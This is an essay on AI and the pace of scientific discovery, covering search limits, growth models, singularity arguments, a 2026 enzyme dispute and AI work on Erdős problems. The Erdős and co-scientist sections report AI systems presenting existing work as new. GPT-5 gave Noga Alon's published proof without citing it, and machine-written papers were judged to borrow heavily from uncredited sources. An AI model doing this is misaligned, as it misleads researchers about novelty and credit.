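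That is far better evidence than Swanson ever had, and the company published its prediction before any trial. Why baricitinib helped is less certain. Other drugs that suppress the immune response also saved lives, so baricitinib probably worked by reducing inflammation, and the more surprising AAK1 link may have contributed little.

### Why better search is a one-off gain

If searchers now find 40 percent of the relevant items, perfect search can give them at most 2.5 times as many. After that, the number they can find grows only as fast as new items arrive. The starting share may well be lower than 40 percent. In a 1985 experiment, David Blair and M. E. Maron watched lawyers search some 40,000 documents for a lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least three-quarters of the relevant ones, but on average they had found about a fifth.

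A Swanson-style discovery requires finding two items, so better search helps more than it does when looking for one. If a searcher has an independent 40 percent chance of finding each item, he finds both only 16 percent of the time. Perfect search would find 6.25 times as many pairs, but only 2.5 times as many single items.

| Share found now | Most that perfect search can add: items | Pairs | Years of 4 percent growth that give the same gain in items |
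|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 25 times | 41 |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 6.25 times | 23 |
| 80% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 6 |

These gains are large, and a field that got 23 years' worth of growth in a few years would seem transformed. But the gains are limited, and less remains to be gained as search approaches perfection.

The effect on later growth depends on the feedback exponent. If researchers can use only a share f of the stock x, the growth equation becomes

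dx/dt = k·(f·x)^m = (k·f^m)·x^m

Better retrieval therefore raises the constant but doesn't change the exponent m. Suppose a stock grows by 2 percent a year while its users find 40 percent of it. If m = 1, perfect search permanently raises growth to 5 percent a year, but growth doesn't accelerate further. If m = 0.5, growth rises to 3.2 percent and then declines as the stock grows. If m = 2, the stock would reach infinity in 50 years without better search and in 8 years with perfect search. Search can hasten a singularity that other feedbacks would cause anyway, but it can't cause one by itself.

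All of this assumes that research is slow because information is hard to find, but testing an idea also takes time. The Albany patients took their capsules for 17 weeks, and a better index would not have shortened the trial.

### AI research assistants

Arrowsmith could list shared words, but its users had to form hypotheses from them. Newer systems read the papers, propose hypotheses and rank them. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, assigns different jobs to several copies of the company's Gemini model. Some search the literature and draft hypotheses, others criticise the drafts, and others compare them in pairs, as in a tournament, and rework the winners.

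José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested the co-scientist on a question his group had just answered but not yet published. The group studies stretches of DNA that travel between bacteria inside virus-like particles. It had spent about ten years finding out how the same stretches reach very different bacterial species. The DNA makes its own shell but takes tails from various viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so using different tails allows the DNA to reach different hosts. Penadés gave the co-scientist a short description of the problem, and two days later it returned five hypotheses, the first of which matched the group's answer. Surprised, he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no.

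The result is less surprising because Penadés and his colleagues had already reported in a 2023 paper that the DNA takes tails from viruses. The co-scientist had that paper to work from, and only had to suggest that the DNA takes tails from viruses of different species. Penadés told *New Scientist* that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together. This is almost exactly Swanson's procedure. The DNA takes tails (A to B) and tails determine the host (B to C), so taking tails might explain the range of hosts. The test had a real answer that the system could not look up, but it was a single question, chosen and described by people who knew which details to include. The researchers had also spent their ten years largely on experiments, which the co-scientist did not have to do.

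In a second test, Gary Peltz and his colleagues at Stanford asked the co-scientist for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It suggested targeting three kinds of protein that control which genes are active. Drugs against two of the three reduced scarring in liver tissue grown in the laboratory, while drugs against two targets that Peltz had picked himself did not. Five targets are too few to show whether the system chooses better than a researcher. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. If he is right, the system retrieved a good answer rather than inventing one, though that answer might still be useful to a doctor who didn't know of it.

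This kind of dispute is becoming common, and AI systems have found forgotten solutions to mathematical problems in much the same way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii se ceartă pe definiția plagiatului* describes a complaint about The AI Scientist, a program from the Japanese company Sakana AI that writes whole research papers. The researcher Byeongjun Park saw a strong resemblance between his method and one in a paper the program had generated. The program's developers denied plagiarism and compared any missing citations to oversights by human authors. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi then asked experts to look for the sources of 50 machine-written research documents, and the experts judged that 24 percent were paraphrased or heavily borrowed from existing work. A system trained on thousands of papers can reuse an idea without being able to trace its source, so someone has to check for novelty with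 a separate, careful search.

### The enzyme dispute of 2026

Such a search covers only what people have published. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, that agents running its Claude models had made a discovery by searching stored DNA sequences "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains why this might matter. Sequence databases double every four years. Conventional software sorts the entries by features chosen beforehand, so it misses other kinds of oddities. Experts notice these, but they cannot read billions of entries.

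The agents looked for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, picked out 3,500 and narrowed those to 20. The work used about 210 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly a thousand per enzyme. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside an enzyme gene in a jumbo phage, a virus of bacteria with an unusually large genome. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for an earlier description. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The enzyme was already known. Anthropic named the whole arrangement ART, but nobody there yet knows what it does.

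Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for years. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says the group had identified it in 2022 and named its members "jumbotrons", but had not published anything on it in a journal or as a preprint. He also denies that it resembles CRISPR. He had used Claude heavily in his work. According to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), extensions gave Claude access to parts of his project files and his group's messages, and he says the two findings concern the same genes in the same viruses.

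Mestre does not claim to know that Anthropic used his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he offers two explanations. The model might have received information from his group in training, or, as he thinks more plausible, people guided the search with more prior knowledge than "autonomous" suggests. In a partial answer reported in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Anthropic said that it knew of no earlier published description, that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists cannot see those conversations.

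A third possibility is that both groups found the same thing independently. Yoon and colleagues report that, in session transcripts, the agent recognises the repeats while reading the raw sequence, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence of how the agent spotted the pattern, and a model with this ability would not have needed Mestre's drafts. But the analysis cannot show what the model had seen in training, and it comes from the company whose claim is in dispute. An outside audit of the training data would be much better evidence, as would a rerun with a model trained before Mestre shared his files.

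How much humans guided the agents depends partly on what counts as guidance. Mestre told the Anadolu news agency, in an interview carried by Sabah, that the agents received a narrow biological problem and a dataset that experts had already prepared. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in a blog post quoted by Scripps News that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London nevertheless saw a real change, because the agents had to decide for themselves what was interesting. These accounts are compatible, since people chose promising material to search and the agents seem to have found the result in it.

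For the information argument, the speed of the discovery matters more than who gets credit for it. Anthropic says that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for such an analysis. If agents can do it in a day, analyzing sequences no longer has to lag behind collecting them, and there are many other enzyme families to search. Comparing the 21 hours with Mestre's four years is misleading, though, because his group was also trying to work out what the system does. Scripps News quotes Sudre's warning that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge", and that work can still go only as fast as laboratory experiments allow.

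The dispute may also make some knowledge harder to retrieve. Mestre is moving his projects to open-source models and has urged other scientists to think twice before using commercial ones. Finkelstein expects many to hesitate now before entering unpublished results into such tools. A literature search cannot find unpublished results, so researchers who keep them from AI assistants will protect their priority, but more work will be duplicated.

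## Economic models in which new ideas come from combining old ones

Swanson got a new hypothesis by connecting two groups of papers. If every new idea arose this way, each one would add material for later ones. Economists have tried to work out how fast knowledge would then grow, and their answers range from a temporary spurt to a singularity. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, traces economists' disagreement about AI and discovery to different assumptions about how knowledge produces more knowledge.

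### More pairs than anyone can test

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared invention to plant breeding. A research station crosses existing varieties and keeps the best offspring, which can then serve as parents.

A stock of n ideas can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500. A new idea can pair with every existing one, so the eleventh adds 10 pairs and the 1,001st adds 1,000. If one new pair in a hundred yields a useful idea, the eleventh idea leads on average to a tenth of another idea, and the 1,001st leads to ten. Once the stock passes a hundred, each new idea leads on average to more than one other, and growth accelerates like a chain reaction.

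However, nobody could test new combinations as fast as they arise. A laboratory that has 1,000 ideas and can test 5,000 pairs a year needs a century to test all its existing pairs. At the same success rate of 1%, it gains 50 useful ideas a year, and would gain no more even if it had a million ideas to combine. Weitzman therefore concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate ideas than by their ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

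In the growth equation, the exponent m then depends on how testing capacity grows. If capacity is constant, the stock of ideas grows by the same number every year (m = 0). If capacity rises in proportion to the stock, because a richer society spends more on research, growth is exponential (m = 1). Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, finds it disappointing that the combinations have almost no effect on the long-run growth rate in Weitzman's model. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, extended the model to cover decisions about how much research to do.

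Patents offer some evidence that inventors combine old ideas. Jones cites research by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades. But patents record successes, so they do not show how many combinations inventors tried and abandoned.

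### Larger combinations and good guesses

Many ideas have more than two ingredients. If each of n ingredients can be either in or out, there are 2^n possible combinations, and one more ingredient doubles the number. A computer that checks them all must double its power to cover a single extra ingredient. Pairs and triples are far more manageable, as this table shows for a machine that can make 10^18 checks:

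| What the machine checks | Ingredients covered | With twice the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.4 billion | 2 billion |
| All triples | 1.8 million | 2.3 million |
| All combinations | 59 | 60 |

Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that even exponentially improving computers cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster. He concedes that much of the theory behind this argument concerns the worst case, and that AI largely consists of rules of thumb for finding good answers without trying every possibility. He adds that these rules have limits too, because for some problems even an approximate answer is too hard to find.

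Good guesses can greatly shorten a search. Suppose one combination of 60 ingredients is the right one, and a guesser judges each ingredient correctly nine times out of ten. A fresh guess gets all 60 right with a probability of 0.9^60, or 0.0018, so success takes about 560 attempts on average, compared with about 10^18 for blind guessing. Doubling the number of attempts allows for six or seven more ingredients, rather than the one that blind guessing would allow. The effort still grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, but the search remains practical for many more of them.

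The example assumes that the guesser can judge each ingredient separately. According to a story that Jones repeats, the economist George Akerlof remarked at a seminar on such calculations that most combinations must be like "chicken ice cream". Chicken and ice cream are both popular, and a guesser who knew only that would recommend the mixture. When the value of one ingredient depends strongly on the others, a guesser has to learn from whole combinations, and there may be few examples of these for a really new kind of idea.

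Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model research as a series of costly tests, with an AI system predicting which ones to run first. If 100 out of a million candidates are good, researchers testing in random order need about 10,000 tests per success. If the AI ranks half of the good candidates in its top 1 percent, the first 50 successes take only 200 tests each. The remaining 50 take almost 20,000 tests each, so the gain lasts only while new candidates keep arriving. In *Superhuman Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl show that better prediction can increase or decrease the demand for later tests, depending on the type of innovation.

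The value of extra tests also depends on how the quality of ideas varies. Jones treats the quality of each combination as a random draw and assumes that people use only the best one found so far. After K draws, the chance that the next sets a record is about 1/K. If outstanding combinations are very rare (a thin-tailed distribution), the best one may improve only with the logarithm of K. Exponential growth in testing then gives linear progress, as in Vinge's logarithm rule for software.

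Jones gets back to exponential progress by assuming that researchers evaluate every combination of an exponentially growing list of ingredients. This assumption is generous because going from 30 ingredients to 60 doubles the quality of the best combination but raises the number of combinations from about a billion to about a billion billion. Researchers could evaluate that many only if they understood the ingredients well enough to reject nearly all the combinations without testing them.

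In his model, a thin tail means that each new idea is a small improvement, so steady growth requires a growing number of them each year. If outstanding ideas were more common, a constant number per year would be enough. He could check this against annual counts of patents and academic papers, which have risen substantially. The rise supports the thin tail, although researchers also publish and patent more when their careers depend on it.

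### The idea production function

Most growth economists leave the combinations out and write

dA/dt = θ·L·A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how the existing stock affects the search for new ideas. Old ideas can help researchers find new ones, but the easy discoveries may already have been made. φ is positive if the first effect is larger and negative if the second is.

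Dividing by A gives the growth rate, θ·L·A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as ideas accumulate unless the number of researchers rises. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, ideas eventually grow at the rate n/(1 − φ). For example, if φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, ideas grow by 2 percent a year.

The supply of human researchers depends on population, which the United Nations expects to peak in the 2080s. The number of machine researchers could keep growing as ideas for building them accumulate. If that number is proportional to A^β, where A is the stock of ideas, then dA/dt is proportional to A^β·A^φ, and the feedback exponent is β + φ. A becomes infinite at a finite date only if β + φ is above 1.

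Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, derive such a function from combinations. In their model a researcher can reach A^φ of the A existing ideas, with φ between 0 and 1. At φ = 0.5 that is 10 ideas out of 100 but only 100 out of 10,000, so the share within reach falls from 10 percent to 1 percent as the stock grows. The ideas within reach form 2^(A^φ) combinations. With different letters from theirs, the output of all researchers together is

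dA/dt = b·L^λ·(2^(q·A^φ) − 1)/q

The constant b is the general rate of success, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The parameter q measures how well researchers cope with the complexity of the possible combinations. As q approaches zero, the formula becomes b·ln 2·L^λ·A^φ, which is the idea production function again.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that q does fall to zero as the stock grows, because the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any method of searching them. AI then has two different effects:

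- Better access to existing knowledge raises φ and so permanently raises the long-run growth rate, λ·n/(1 − φ). With λ = 1 and researchers growing by 1 percent a year, an increase in φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises growth from 2 percent to 2.5 percent.
- Better prediction of which combinations will work raises b or, for a time, q. Growth is faster on the way to the long-run rate, but that rate stays the same.

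Better access brings a permanent gain in this model because the share of the archive that researchers reach shrinks as the archive grows, and better tools slow the shrinking. The earlier finding that better retrieval cannot change the feedback exponent doesn't apply here, because it assumed that searchers reach a fixed share. Even in this model, φ can't exceed 1, the value at which researchers reach the whole archive. A constant number of researchers would then produce exponential growth, but nothing faster.

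The assumption about q matters far more. If q settles at any positive value, the growth rate eventually rises without limit. The formula even reaches infinity at a finite date, since 2^(q·A^φ) outgrows every power of A. Agrawal and colleagues prefer to let q approach zero because unbounded growth rates would break "any reasonable growth model". This modelling choice is not evidence against runaway growth, and they accept that AI might conceivably change the production of knowledge dramatically.

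### How much harder ideas have become to find

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the difficulty directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of some result, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working on it, and called the ratio research productivity. Transistor counts doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5 percent a year.

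Research also appears to have become less productive in other fields. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent.

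These numbers imply values of φ. If θ is constant, research productivity changes in proportion to A^(φ−1), so 1 − φ equals the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of A:

| Measure of ideas | Growth per year | Fall in research productivity per year | Implied φ | Research effort needed after each doubling to keep the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 35% | 6.8% | 0.8 | 1.14 times as much |
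| US productivity | about 1.6% | 5.1% | −2.1 | 8.6 times as much |

By the first measure, machine researchers would cause a runaway if their number grew faster than the 0.2 power of the transistor count. A 15 percent increase in effective research on chips for each doubling of computing power would be enough. By the second measure, their number would have to grow faster than the cube of productivity. The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore compatible with a runaway in one field and stagnation in the rest of the economy.

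The chip figure probably understates the difficulty, because it counts researchers but not the help they got from computers. As Sullivan had pointed out in 1998, engineers used each generation of computers to design the next, yet they needed 18 times as many people even with these vastly better tools.

The economy-wide figure is also hard to reconcile with the model of Agrawal and colleagues, in which φ cannot be negative. The two are compatible only if productivity rises by less than 25 percent each time the stock of ideas doubles.

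There are two common explanations for the decline, and AI would affect them differently. One is that researchers have to learn more before they reach the frontier. Agrawal and colleagues note that people now get PhDs at older ages and work in larger teams. The other is that researchers have already found the easy ideas. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, accept that an AI might escape the first problem by mastering far more knowledge than a person can. But they argue that if nature itself limits which ideas are left to find, a more capable researcher would not change that limit.

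### When machines do the research

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion output becomes infinite in finite time.

If machines took over all research while people still made the goods, including the machines, the number of machines would grow roughly in step with knowledge. β would then be about 1, and a Type II explosion would require φ above zero. The explosion would happen with the chip figure for φ but not with the economy-wide figure.

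The outcome changes if machines also make the machines. Let K be the number of machines, and let the economy invest a fixed share s of its output:

dK/dt = s·A·K

dA/dt = θ·K·A^φ

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dK/dA = (s/θ)·A^(1−φ). Integrating shows that K grows as (s/θ)·A^(2−φ)/(2 − φ), once the starting values no longer matter. Putting this back into the second equation gives

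dA/dt = s·A²/(2 − φ)

The feedback exponent is exactly 2, however negative φ is. A φ of −2 halves the speed compared with a φ of 0, so harder ideas slow the process but don't stop it. The same effect occurs in Johansen and Sornette's model, where two feedbacks that are too weak separately can produce a singularity together.

Complete automation may not even be necessary. In another version, machines do a share a of the tasks in producing goods and a share r of the tasks in research, and more of one task can make up for less of another fairly easily. If output is proportional to knowledge, growth explodes when

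r > (1 − a)·(1 − φ)

With equal shares, the threshold is about 76 percent of tasks when φ is −2.1 and half of tasks when φ is 0. Charles Jones later marked one step of the published proof as wrong, credited Philip Trammell with a correct version, and linked to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

Aghion and colleagues think it more natural to assume that tasks cannot replace one another so easily. A research project still needs experiments, however quickly machines read the literature. If nine-tenths of the work becomes a thousand times faster and one-tenth does not speed up, the project becomes 9.9 times faster. Making the same nine-tenths a million times faster raises the overall speedup only to just under 10. Steadily automating the remaining tasks raises the rate of exponential growth without causing an explosion, because people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With φ at −2.1, effective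 research effort must grow by 6.2 percent a year to give 2 percent growth in ideas.

History supports this picture so far. By their figures, the fastest computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants have improved only modestly in the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. Even if a superintelligence raised productivity without limit in some tasks, the other tasks would still limit economic growth.

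The strength of this objection depends on whether the slow tasks are permanent. Biologists used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein in the laboratory. Since 2020, AI models have predicted many of these shapes well enough to make the experiment unnecessary. Drug trials have so far been much harder to replace, because they test what a substance does in a living body over months. Neither case gives a reliable estimate of what share of research must stay slow.

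### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked in economic data for signs of an approaching singularity. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he defined a singularity as a boundary after which rapid progress in computing and AI makes growth in the whole economy accelerate sharply.

His central question was how easily computing can substitute for other things. Suppose the price of computing falls by 90 percent. If computing is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, people buy about three times as much and spend two-thirds less on it. It becomes a trivial part of the economy, as farming did in rich countries, and the slow sectors determine overall growth. If the elasticity is 2, people buy a hundred times as much and spend ten times as much on it. Computing then makes up a growing share of the economy and pulls overall growth up towards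 its own rate.

Agrawal and colleagues report William Nordhaus's conclusion that a singularity by this route is highly unlikely. The later version of his paper, published in 2021, applied seven tests to the supply side of the economy, and five were negative. Productivity growth, for example, should have been accelerating. The economist Robert Gordon, whom Agrawal and colleagues quote, estimates that the part of American growth not due to more labour or capital averaged 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, but only 0.40 percent from 2004 to 2014. In the two positive tests, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but slowly.

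Nordhaus had good evidence that computers up to that time were not setting off runaway growth. But his data predate today's AI systems, and he was looking for machines that replace other inputs throughout the economy. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a singularity could instead begin with a change in how people produce knowledge. An early sign would be that research productivity stops falling, which could happen well before any change in how income is divided between labour and capital.

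### Proportional gains

Philosophers have argued about the same feedback in terms of intelligence. David Chalmers stated Good's argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that people will build a machine with human-level intelligence and, soon afterwards, one more intelligent than any person. Repeating the process would lead to a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

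The last step depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, then after 73 generations the machines could be about a thousand times as intelligent as the first.

This supplies the premise about the size of the gains that Good's version lacked, but the result also depends on how long each generation takes. If every generation takes a year, growth is exponential. If the first takes a year and design time is inversely proportional to intelligence, infinitely many generations fit into eleven years, much like the doublings in Yudkowsky's story.

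Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but disputes the assumptions about growth. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly by arguing that a small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer, while an average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections are convincing. They leave the thesis with little support, though they don't show that it is false.

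Walsh makes a similar distinction between being good at a task and being able to improve one's own ability. He observed that deep learning had made machines better at recognising speech without making them better at inventing learning methods. That was a fair point in 2016, but AI systems have since begun to do part of the research on AI, so the disagreement now is about how much they speed it up.

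Walsh also expects diminishing returns, because early improvements to an AI system are often easy and later ones hard. If each gain is half the one before, the total can never pass a fixed limit, but if the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows forever, though it reaches only 7.5 after a thousand steps and 14.4 after a million. Walsh cites the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen and Mark Greaves as a reason returns might fall. This is the idea that the deeper scientists look into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it.

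As evidence of how quickly returns fall, Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. The chess and Go results depend on the scale, however, because players' strength is measured in Elo points. Every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. Walsh notes the same difficulty with intelligence in general, since exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale.

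The choice of scale also affects Thorstad's reply to Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined the speed at which intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit. He considered a case in which effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to it, which gives a feedback exponent of 2. In his example, intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. He based the falling recalcitrance on Moore's Law, assuming that the effort behind it had stayed roughly constant.

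Thorstad points out that the effort had in fact risen 18-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance had been increasing. For hardware this is wrong on Bostrom's definition. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors that engineers added to a chip each year rose about three-million-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of the transistor count, each doubling of the count adds the same amount of intelligence, and the effort per doubling did rise 18-fold. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, when the transistor count of the best chips grew by that factor. Rejecting that figure, as most people would, still leaves a very wide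 range of possible exponents.

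## The Erdős problems: AI that found old proofs and AI that wrote new ones

Laboratory work determined how quickly most of the discoveries described so far were made, but a mathematical proof doesn't require a laboratory, patients or a factory. Mathematics is therefore a natural place to look for evidence that better search and machine creativity can speed up research. The best-documented test involves a long list of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

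Erdős had no settled home and stayed with colleagues as he travelled. He posed thousands of problems before he died in 1996, often offering money for a solution. Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which were solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. He put the list on a website, and by the second half of 2026 it held 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

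### Ten solutions that already existed

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on social media that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Bloom's site had listed them as "open", which meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

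OpenAI published a fuller account the next month, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), with Weil among the authors. It treats "open" as a rough sign that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find it. A failed search is weak evidence that a problem is hard. A 1976 paper had solved problem 490, for example, but its title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", could describe hundreds of papers.

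Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke ran the searches. For every problem marked open, they gave GPT-5 a link to the problem's page or a screenshot and told it to look for a solution or partial progress despite the label. They sent many of these queries in parallel and used GPT-5 again to filter the answers. Besides the ten solutions, they found notable partial results on ten other problems.

Some of the solutions were well hidden. Problem 339 came from a 100-page paper full of other questions, which about 700 later papers cite. GPT-5 found the answer at the first attempt. The solution to problem 1043 was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and it relied on an earlier paper in German. The answer to problem 515 followed from a more general theorem in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his question. A keyword search would probably have missed it because the paper uses different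 terms.

In one case GPT-5 added a small step of its own. Problem 750 is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges, and asks for a large group of points with no edges between them. GPT-5 found a paper proving that there are two such groups which together contain nearly all the points. GPT-5 then took the larger group, which answers Erdős's question.

Apart from steps like that one, this was retrieval and not creativity in Boden's sense, since the ideas were not new. It was very good retrieval, of the kind Bush had wanted for Mendel's forgotten paper. But the gain is limited, because each forgotten solution can be rediscovered only once.

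An old proof is harder to notice when a system presents it as new. Bubeck and colleagues include an account by two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 about a coding problem that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it produced an elegant proof of half the answer, and they worked out the other half. They then learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the full result almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his. When asked about the result in a fresh query, GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper, which GPT-5 had not mentioned when it gave the proof.

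### The first new solutions

Around the turn of the year, amateurs began to get new proofs from publicly available models. Quanta Magazine tells the story of Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of college. They found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problem as easier than it was. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted what he took to be the first fully autonomous AI solution of an open Erdős problem. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

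By 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Another AI system translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the problem as minor and says it was solved with known methods. Problem 397 was also solved that month, but it turned out to have been a question in a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team, so the solution was not the first.

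Later that month a team led by Google DeepMind reported a much more systematic search, in which it ran a system based on the company's Gemini model on 700 problems marked open. Of 200 proposed solutions that experts could grade, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question that Erdős had meant. The team first counted five of these as seemingly new and eight as earlier solutions that the system had found. Quanta Magazine gives four and nine, probably because an earlier solution to one of the five had since been found. The team concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

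Even with formal proofs, solved problems must be counted carefully. In May a separate DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. Some of the others were variants or parts of a larger question.

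The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a public register of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates new solutions from literature searches and from translations into Lean, and the same problem can appear under more than one heading. Adding up its entries therefore overstates how many problems AI has solved.

### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted a 1946 conjecture by Erdős. He had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n.

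Erdős did better by letting a longer distance in the grid count as the unit. Because 5 = 1² + 2², each point well inside a grid has eight others at distance √5. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², it has sixteen at distance √65, and 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 gives thirty-two. Each further prime of the right kind (one more than a multiple of 4) doubles the number of neighbours. But the distance grows too, so it takes a much larger grid to make use of them. The number of unit distances comes to about

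n^(1 + c/log log n)

where c is a constant. The second term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In other words, for any fixed ε above zero, n^(1+ε) unit distances should be impossible once n is large enough. The best upper limit that anyone has proved, in 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

The model found point sets of unlimited size that do reach n^(1+ε) for a fixed ε. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof, which works roughly as follows:

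1. The grid points are the complex numbers a + bi with whole a and b, and they form a number system with its own primes. Erdős kept this system and used more and more primes. The model kept a fixed set of ordinary primes and moved through larger and larger number systems.
2. In the larger systems each number has f complex coordinates instead of one. The model chose systems in which a number that has absolute value 1 in one coordinate has it in all of them.
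3. An ordinary prime such as 101 can split into f pairs of factors in such a system. Every pair offers a choice, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with f, and enough of them lead to numbers of absolute value 1. Adding one of these numbers to a point moves it by exactly one unit in every coordinate.
4. The construction takes all the points in a window of fixed size and keeps one coordinate of each. A complex coordinate is a point in the plane, no two points land on the same spot, and the unit steps are still one unit long.

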